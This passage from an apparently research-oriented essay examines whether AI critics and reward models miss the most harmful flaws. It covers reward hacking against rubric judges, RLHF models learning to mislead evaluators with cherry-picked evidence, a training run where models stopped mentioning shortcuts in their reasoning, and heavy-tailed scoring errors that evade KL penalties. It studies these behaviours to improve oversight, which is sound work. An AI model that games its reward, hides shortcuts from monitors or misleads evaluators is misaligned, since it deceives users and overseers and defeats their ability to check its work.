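Most of the studies so far tested critics on work from systems that had never trained against them. When developers train a system on a critic's verdicts, the system changes in response, so a detection rate measured before training may no longer hold. Several experiments show that critics can miss a larger share of the flaws after this training. None of these experiments directly measured whether the missed flaws also become more severe. In theory, that depends on whether the most harmful shortcuts also earn the most reward.

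### Why missed errors survive without any intent to deceive

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so errors that the critic detects become rarer. Training does little to remove the errors that the critic misses, because they don't lower the score.

Suppose an AI system writes reports, of which 10% contain an invented citation and another 10% overstate their conclusions. The critic looks up every reference, so it rejects 90% of the reports with invented citations, but it rejects only 10% of those that overstate their conclusions. Developers train the system on the reports that pass, then repeat the process. If the system learns to reproduce the mix of reports it trains on, after three rounds only about 0.01% of its reports contain an invented citation, while about 8% still overstate their conclusions. Nearly all the remaining errors are overstated conclusions, which the critic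 usually misses. This happens even if the system has no information about what the critic checks, because the critic's rejections change the mix of reports it trains on.

Both errors became rarer in this example, so training reduced the total harm. A missed error becomes more common only if answers that contain it score higher than sound ones. An overstated conclusion might raise a report's score by making the report look more useful. Missed errors can also become more common when a task is too hard for the model, because a convincing wrong answer may score higher than "I don't know".

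The model also has to produce the error by chance before training can reinforce it, however much reward the error would earn. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known biases into an AI judge so that they could see when a model in training began to exploit them. They distinguish how easily a model discovers a bias from how well the model can exploit it.

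### When the more harmful shortcut pays better

Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. But the reward for a shortcut also depends on how much it gains when the critic misses it, so training can favor a shortcut that the critic catches fairly often.

Suppose a research system can take two shortcuts. Shortcut A skips a formatting check, and shortcut B skips testing the main assumption. Either one earns a gain g if the critic misses it and costs 3 if the critic catches it. If d is the detection rate, the average value of a shortcut is

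$$(1-d)\,g - 3d$$

| Shortcut | Gain if missed | Detection rate | Average value | Severity | Expected harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: skip the formatting check | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B: skip testing the main assumption | 5 | 50% | 1.0 | 100 | 50 |

The critic catches the severe flaw 30 percentage points more often than the minor one, a wider gap than in most of the studies of code and scientific papers. Training still favors B because B gains much more when the critic misses it.

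If the detection rate for B rises above 60%, B becomes worth less than 0.2 and training favors A. Around that point, a small improvement in the critic has a very large effect. Raising the rate from 59% to 61% would cut the expected harm from 41 to 39 if the model stayed with B, but to 0.8 if it switched to A. A real model would probably switch more gradually, but the example shows how training could support the optimist's view as well as the pessimist's.

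More generally, if c is the cost when the critic catches a shortcut, the shortcut pays as long as

$$d < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If the penalty for a caught shortcut is 3, the critic must catch at least 25% of shortcuts that gain 1 to remove the incentive to take them. It must catch 62.5% of those that gain 5 and about 87% of those that gain 20. The formula doesn't include severity, so severity affects training only if it correlates with the gain, the detection rate or the penalty. Training therefore makes the remaining flaws more severe when the most harmful shortcuts also gain the most and the critic doesn't catch them often enough to offset the gain.

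Developers could also increase the penalty for severe flaws. At a detection rate of 50%, a penalty above 4.6 for B would make A the better choice. But the critic would have to recognize how severe a flaw is, and its false alarms about severe flaws would penalize honest work more heavily.

Harmful shortcuts in research plausibly often bring large gains. Skipping a test of the main assumption saves more work than skipping a format check, and it avoids a failure that could invalidate the whole result. But some severe flaws bring no gain. A filename that reveals the purpose of a safety test can invalidate the experiment, yet it saves no effort and doesn't make the paper more convincing, so there is no reason to expect training to favor it. Some profitable shortcuts are also nearly harmless, such as adding headings that make an answer look more thorough. The correlation between gain and severity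 probably varies by task.

### Rare errors that earn enormous scores

Shortcut B gains 5, but a scoring system might overrate a few answers by thousands. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyze what happens in that case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write an answer's score U as its true quality V plus a scoring error X:

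$$U = V + X$$

The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose developers keep only answers with very high scores. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, on average half of a high score comes from real quality, so a stricter threshold still selects better answers. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, an extreme score almost always comes from an enormous error, so the selected answers are no better on average than the original ones.

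Developers usually also penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which compares how likely the model was to produce each output before and after training. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can't prevent the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. They construct a model that behaves almost exactly as before but very rarely gives an answer with a huge scoring error.

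For example, a model can raise its average score by at least 10 if 1% of its answers have errors above 1,000, or if one in 10,000 has an error above 100,000. The table gives the KL divergence for two invented distributions of errors, a heavy-tailed one where the original chance of an error above t is 1/t³ and a light-tailed one where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Size of the error | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
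|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty meant to keep the model close to its original behavior almost disappears as the errors become rarer and larger, whereas with a light tail it stays about the same. The penalty can therefore favor heavy-tailed flaws that are very rare and very badly overrated. Such flaws are also hard to find by sampling. An auditor who checked 1,000 random answers would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs once in 10,000.

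This doesn't yet show that the remaining flaws are harmful. Kwa and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic when the trained model is no better than the original, and in a toy model they use "severity" to mean the size of the scoring error. A badly overrated answer might be harmless nonsense. The theorem also shows only that a model can score highly without being better than the original, and training might find a better model with an equally high score.

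The two open reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. That reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, since earlier experiments showed that true quality can fall when training optimizes hard for a reward model's score. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and quality aren't independent.

A score with a maximum, such as a rating from 1 to 10, rules out the extreme case, but limits can also cause problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares for a reward with upper and lower limits, and so has no incentive to take huge losses into account. The fixed penalty of 3 in the shortcut example has the same defect, because the model loses no more points for a disastrous flaw than for a formatting slip.

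### What models learned from human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found evidence that ordinary training can make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people are likely to approve. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

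After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, but the models' accuracy barely improved. Among questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. For the passages, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

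Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. For the passages, one of the reward models was trained on a widely used dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because they found that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. The trained model made fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first. On the passages, it sometimes supported a wrong answer with true but cherry-picked quotations. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

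The experiment didn't measure how serious the flaws were, because the evaluators judged only whether an answer was right or wrong, but one comparison gives a hint. Code from the trained model passed all the evaluators' own tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Code from the original model passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, though it often failed the evaluators' first test. So the code that got past the evaluators was further from correct, although failing more tests doesn't necessarily mean doing more harm.

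### What models learn from rubrics

Developers now often train models against a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, with another model acting as the critic that judges which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this method on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of three leading models.

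They looked at the criteria that the model newly met during training, according to the judge it was trained against. With the weak judge, the share of these judgments that all three leading models rejected rose over training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The judges made much the same kinds of mistake throughout training. In 36.0% of the wrongly credited criteria, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as though the answer had said it. About seven in ten therefore involved missing content, which fits the evidence that language models are bad at noticing omissions. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. The stability over training counts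 against the idea that training steadily pushes models toward stranger kinds of error, at least in runs of this length.

The rubric itself caused a different problem. On medical questions, the three leading models compared the original model's answers with its answers after training against the stronger judge. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 for completeness, but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

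Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics gave too little weight to correctness and omission. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. It's much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead. During training, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers haven't shown that the weights caused this, and they ran each version of the training only once.

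A checklist helps a critic find omissions in finished work, but training against one can reduce omissions while increasing false statements. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, an unsupported statement was more than twice as likely as an omission to be a major error. If the same were true of these medical answers, training could make the average remaining flaw more severe while improving the score. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't grade the false statements by harm, but they did weight their figures for wrongly credited criteria by each criterion's importance in the rubric. None of these experiments comes closer to measuring severity.

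Other recent work tries to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. It tracks how often the training judge marks a criterion as met when a stronger judge disagrees, but not how harmful the resulting errors are. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Leaving out criteria at random may not help with a danger that none of them mention, while a repair might add the missing criterion if somebody thinks of it.

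### A penalty on what the model writes while reasoning

The same pressure can affect a model's account of its own work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and critics can read this reasoning for signs of a shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

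Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26% in relative terms, while words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer covered the reasoning, those words stayed about as frequent as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

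If the signs in the solutions track the actual number of shortcuts, those the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. A critic that relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts could have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start of the run and at most 63.6% at the end. Anyone who judged the training by the wording alone would have thought the problem was shrinking. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

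These figures count shortcuts but don't measure their severity, so the unmentioned ones could have been trivial or serious. If every mention of a shortcut drew the same penalty, the model would have as much reason to stop mentioning harmful shortcuts as minor ones. A smaller share of shortcuts would then be detected at every level of severity, and the undetected ones would do more harm in total even if they were no more serious on average.

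### Retraining the critic alongside the model

Developers can update the critic while the model trains. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested an early version of this approach at OpenAI, using grade-school math problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers instructed the prover to be convincing, sometimes with a correct solution and sometimes with an incorrect one. Before each round, they retrained the verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds.

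Verifiers generally became harder to fool. After the first round, no prover managed within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier that had a hundredth of its computing power. A verifier with a thousandth could still be fooled for several more rounds. The provers instructed to be right also became more accurate, though still less accurate than a prover trained only for correct answers, and people found their solutions easier to check.

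Early in training, the wrong solutions that convinced the verifier contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with one small flaw. People working under a time limit also seemed to find the later ones harder to judge, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design problems. The later flaws took up less of the text, but the final answer was still wrong, so a user who relied on it would have been no better off.

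Retraining failed when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and when the two were the same size. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. In another version, the prover had no assigned role and was trained only to get high scores from the verifier, which is closer to ordinary training. Repeated retraining usually delayed the point at which high scores came from wrong answers, but it didn't protect the verifier against every other kind of prover. People also didn't clearly get better at judging the solutions.

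The experiment also depended on known answers. The researchers could mark every wrong solution as wrong, including those that had fooled the verifier, so the verifier could learn from each flaw it had missed. Without known answers, someone has to find a flaw before the verifier can learn from it. Christiano's low-stakes argument has the same limit.

Retraining also removes the shortcuts with the highest average value first, and these may not be the most harmful. Suppose the research system has a third option, shortcut C, which drops inconvenient data. It gains 4 when missed, the critic catches it 45% of the time, and its severity is 300. Its average value is 0.85, so training at first favors B, which is worth 1.0. Developers then discover B and retrain the critic to catch it 90% of the time. B's average value falls to -2.2, so training moves on to C, and the expected harm per use rises from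 50 to 165. If the developers then discover C and retrain the critic again, only A remains and the harm drops to 0.8. Retraining can therefore greatly reduce harm in the end but increase it along the way, which matters if people are using the system's work in the meantime.

Developers could avoid the bad intermediate step by looking for harmful shortcuts before the model adopts them and retraining the critic on the worst ones first. People are also likely to notice a flaw that does severe, immediate damage and soon add it to the critic's training. But a slow-acting flaw, like the one in leaded gasoline, could remain through many rounds of training before anyone had an example to show the critic.

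## Which studies could decide the question

Both sides can accept that critics catch severe flaws somewhat more often than minor ones, so another benchmark showing a 10-point gap would not settle much. They disagree about the most severe flaws. Optimists predict that detection of these flaws, including omissions and selective framing, approaches 100% and stays there after training against the critic. Pessimists predict that critics mostly miss at least one kind of severe flaw, and that training makes it a larger part of the remaining harm. Five kinds of study could produce results that only one side expects.

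### Planted flaws matched for subtlety

Experiments with planted flaws often mix up how harmful a flaw is with how hard it is to see, as with the deliberately subtle bugs that contractors inserted to test CriticGPT. A better experiment would vary severity and subtlety separately. For example, experimenters could change "less than" to "less than or equal to" both in a function that draws a chart and in one that limits the dose from a drug pump. The edit is about equally easy to overlook in both, so comparing detection rates would show whether the critic checks more carefully where mistakes are dangerous.

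Researchers could also hold severity constant and vary the kind of flaw. In the hospital example, one version of the summary would give false figures for the five hospitals where waits rose, a second would leave those hospitals out, and a third would put them in an appendix. The flaws would be equally severe because each version would lead the board to buy the same bad software.

Optimists expect severe flaws to leave more traces. Flaws matched for subtlety leave about the same number, so an experiment that uses only matched flaws can't test this expectation. It also needs a set of naturally occurring flaws, in which the severe ones may be easier to see.

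Artificial flaws can also be too easy to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 language models short chip designs written as code, one at a time with a specification, and asked whether each design was correct. On the same 42 designs, the models missed real bugs in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and synthetic bugs in 9 of 504 (1.8%). The real bugs came from AI systems that were trying to write correct code, while each synthetic bug was made by a single small change, such as swapping an operator. A test that used only synthetic bugs would have understated the miss rate by a factor of three. Mahmud didn't grade the bugs by severity, so the difference could be larger or smaller for severe ones. The models also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs, which helped keep their miss rates low.

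Experimenters can make the test more realistic by putting real flaws back into the work, for instance by undoing a past bug fix. These flaws arose naturally, although someone eventually found them.

Detection rates for errors planted in scientific papers vary widely. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested seven AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one error inserted in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer, a small model trained for the job, mentioned 27% of the errors, and the next best mentioned 21%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors into papers from eight fields, and the best system it tested caught 71.6%. That system used GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, but the errors also differed, so the two rates don't show how much the model mattered.

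The system that Nguyen and colleagues tested caught 85% of the errors in experimental design and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas and numbers. If a badly designed experiment usually does more harm than a wrong sign, this result fits the view that the flaws critics miss matter least. However, nobody graded how harmful the errors were. An AI model also wrote the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may find such errors easy to notice.

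ProReviewer's working notes mentioned some errors that its reviews left out. Experimenters should therefore record both what a critic notices and what it reports. A critic that notices a severe flaw but doesn't report it may only need different instructions.

An optimist should reconsider if critics miss a third of the severe omissions or framing flaws in a realistic set, and a pessimist should if critics catch more than 95% of the severe flaws of every kind. Either result would leave the total harm uncertain, because experimenters choose how many flaws of each kind to plant.

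### Two critics and the flaws that neither finds

Comparing the flaws that two critics find separately gives an estimate of how many both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose one critic finds 40 real flaws, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's flaws. If that critic is equally good at finding the others, then 30 is half of the total, so there are 60 flaws. The critics found 50 different flaws between them, which leaves 10 that both missed. In general, if the critics find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m of them, the estimated total is

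$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) explain in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that this formula assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. When some are much harder, the estimate is too low. In the next example, two critics each find 75% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group.

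| Flaws | Real number | Found by each critic | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 30 | 22.5 | 40 |
| Hard | 60 | 6 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Both groups pooled | 100 | 36 | 23.1 | 56 |

The pooled estimate implies that the critics missed about 7 flaws, but they missed 51. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer. This is one reason to run the method separately for each severity level, though doing so corrects the error only if flaws of the same severity are about equally hard to find. The other reason is that a single total doesn't show whether 10 missed flaws are typos or serious errors.

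Splitting the flaws by severity leaves few in the most severe group. If one critic finds four critical flaws and the other finds three, with two in common, the estimate is that both missed one. If they have only one in common, the estimate rises to six. Researchers would need to pool results from many pieces of work to get a stable number.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on real inspections, in which software professionals at NASA had looked for defects in requirements documents. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions were typically off by 5% to 16%. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) was more positive about using only two. It found in simulations that a version that allows for inspectors of different ability works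 well when its assumptions hold. But *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) points out that real software doesn't fully meet the assumptions.

The assumption of independence is especially doubtful for AI critics. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so a few of these may be reasonable answers. Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of independent judges. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, this number is

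$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges would never raise that number above about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that another panel of ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Critics may also share more errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

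Pairing an AI critic with a person should reduce the overlap. Nguyen and colleagues found that human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs of the same papers. Human reviewers wrote 80% of the comments on novelty and other issues that concern a whole paper, while AI reviewers wrote most of the technical comments. But critics who specialize in different kinds of flaws find too few of the same ones, which makes the estimate too high. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two critics rarely invent the same flaw. Someone therefore has to confirm each flaw before it is counted.

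An optimist should take an estimate of many severe missed flaws seriously if it comes from a team of at least four varied critics and someone has confirmed the flaws they found, since shared blind spots would make the real number even higher. An estimate near zero should move a pessimist much less. If another 40 flaws were invisible to both critics in the first example, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60.

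### Following approved work to see what goes wrong

Researchers can also wait for missed flaws to cause trouble, then look back at what the reviewers saw. They have done this for years in breast cancer screening. Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, followed 55,010 women in Britain. Screening found 463 cancers, and another 260 were found after a clear mammogram but before the next screening was due. The cancers found between screenings were larger, with a median diameter of 21.5 mm against 14 mm, and 31% were of the most aggressive grade, against 15% of those found by screening.

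This supports the pessimist's prediction less than it first appears to. When doctors looked again at the earlier mammograms of 225 women whose later cancers were invasive, they could see only 29 of the cancers. The other 87% of the images looked normal or benign even in hindsight. Of the 29 visible cancers, 52% were of the most aggressive grade, compared with 33% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fast-growing cancers are also more likely to cause symptoms before the next screening, so severe cases are overrepresented among those that come to light.

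A study of AI work would need the same second look. Investigators should go back to the exact files the critic had and sort each failure into one of three groups: the flaw was visible, there were faint signs of it, or there was no sign of it. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) did something similar when they had both an AI system and two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women. Investigators should also mix in files from work that caused no trouble, because a flaw looks more obvious to someone who knows the work failed.

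Much of the data needed to answer this question already exists for software. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of code reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of code changes written by AI agents, lists open questions, including which changes reach production and stay there without anyone reverting or urgently fixing them. Researchers would still have to grade the harm each failure caused.

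A randomized trial would be the most convincing study. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) describes one in Sweden that assigned 105,934 women to screening either with AI support or by the standard method. Cancers that came to light later occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, and fewer of them were large (38 against 48). But even with so many women, the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer later cancers to 18% more. A company could randomly assign code changes to review with or without an AI critic and count the serious failures, but it would need a great many changes if failures are this rare.

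Optimists should reconsider if serious failures keep tracing back to flaws that were visible in the files. Pessimists should if a large body of approved work causes few serious failures over several years, and most of those come from warnings that people ignored. This study can't count harm that nobody notices. For example, the board that bought the scheduling software might blame longer waits on a shortage of nurses.

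### Training against one critic for longer and longer

A training sweep could measure how harmful the missed errors are, which the earlier training experiments did not do. Researchers would train a model against a fixed critic and save copies after, for instance, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Each copy would do the same tasks. Independent experts, with more time and better tools than the critic, would look for the flaws that the critic missed and grade their severity.

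The total harm from missed flaws is a better measure than their average severity, because the average can rise while the total falls. Suppose that 1,000 reports contain 100 missed flaws with an average severity of 2 before training, and 20 with an average severity of 5 afterwards. The average has risen, but the total harm has fallen from 200 to 100.

Experts should examine the highest-scoring answers as well as a random sample because, according to the theory of heavy-tailed errors, the answers with the worst flaws may be rare and badly overrated. The researchers should also repeat each run and compare it with one that rewards correct answers directly. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the critic caused a change or any long training would have done the same. Retraining the critic in a further run on the flaws that the experts find would be closer to what a careful developer does.

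If total harm from missed flaws rises with the length of training while the critic's scores improve, an optimist can no longer rely on detection rates measured before training. If total harm falls at every step, on several tasks and with several critics, a pessimist should give up the claim that training concentrates harm in the flaws critics miss. This study would probably be the most informative of the five. It still depends on experts who can recognize the flaws, and a small model may never discover the harmful shortcuts that a more capable one would.

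### Grading severity without knowing what the critic caught

All of these studies need severity grades, and graders who know which flaws the critic caught may be biased. Suppose that 20% of caught flaws and 20% of missed flaws are severe. If graders assume that missed flaws must be minor, and downgrade a quarter of the severe ones, only 15% of missed flaws will appear severe. The study will then seem to show that missed flaws matter less. Graders who know that a flaw caused an accident may instead overrate its severity.

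The remedy is to rewrite every flaw as a short neutral description, mix caught and missed flaws together, and give the list to at least two people who don't know which flaws were caught. The rewriting matters because a critic's style can reveal where a comment came from. In *RTLReviewBench*, two AI judges assessed whether reviewers had correctly explained the bugs they flagged. The judges weren't told which model had written each explanation, yet both scored models from their own family more favorably, one of them by up to 9 percentage points.

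Graders should also estimate how many minor flaws would do as much harm as each severe one, because severity labels alone don't measure how much of the harm comes from the flaws critics miss.

The cheapest study would regrade the severity of flaws in existing benchmarks, using graders who don't know which ones the critic caught. If critics no longer appeared to catch severe flaws more often than minor ones, the case that missed flaws matter least would be weaker. If the gap grew, as it might with more accurate labels, that would mean critics are more sensitive to severity than the current figures suggest. The study would not cover flaws that nobody has found.

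### How many severe flaws a study needs

A perfect score on a small test says little about rare misses. If a critic misses a share p of severe flaws, its chance of catching all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score can't rule out at 95% confidence, which is approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. By the same rule, a critic that catches all 300 severe flaws in a test could still miss 1% of such flaws in general. On the earlier scale, where a critical flaw has a severity of 1,000, a 1% miss rate leaves an expected harm of 10 per critical flaw, the same as the harm per major flaw if the critic missed every major flaw.

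Someone who can't tolerate a single disaster needs a much larger test. To demonstrate the detection rate of about 99.9% from the earlier example, a critic would have to catch about 3,000 severe flaws without missing any. In MCR-Bench, just under 1% of the defects were critical, so a natural collection with 3,000 critical defects would contain more than 300,000 defects altogether.

Planting flaws makes it easier to get a large sample, but the flaws have to differ from one another. If 300 planted flaws are copies of ten basic mistakes, and the critic either catches or misses all the copies of each mistake, the test effectively has only ten trials. Even with a perfect score, the critic's true miss rate could then still be as high as about 26%.

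When misses are rare, mistakes in the answer key also matter more. In his original set of 120 designs, Mahmud found that half of the apparent misses (59 of 118) came from six designs that weren't faulty but had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulation.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that partly avoids the need for huge samples. The method measures how likely each of a small set of queries is to produce a harmful response, then extrapolates from the most dangerous ones to the much larger number of queries a model will receive in use. Researchers could adapt this by running a critic many times on each severe flaw and recording how often it misses the flaw. The forecast would hold only if the test flaws resemble real ones, so it couldn't predict a blind spot that none of the test flaws expose.

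### Harms that come late or only once

All five studies would miss some slow-acting harms. A study that followed approved products for two years would have missed the slow damage from leaded gasoline. The effects of an AI system's advice on a building material or a school curriculum could be just as slow to appear. Experimenters can plant a slow-acting flaw only if they already know about the danger, and graders who don't know about it will rate the flaw as minor.

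Past disasters offer a partial substitute. Researchers could give a critic the documents that reviewers had before an accident and see whether it identifies the flaw that caused the accident. But a modern language model was probably trained on accounts of the accident, so researchers would need obscure cases or a model trained only on text from before the accident.

A harm that can happen only once is even harder to study. If a company releases a dangerous AI system because of a mistaken safety assessment, or someone publishes the plans for Wentworth's fusion generator, the first failure may be the one that matters. Researchers would have to study smaller failures instead, and would again face the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, of judging a real danger from substitutes.
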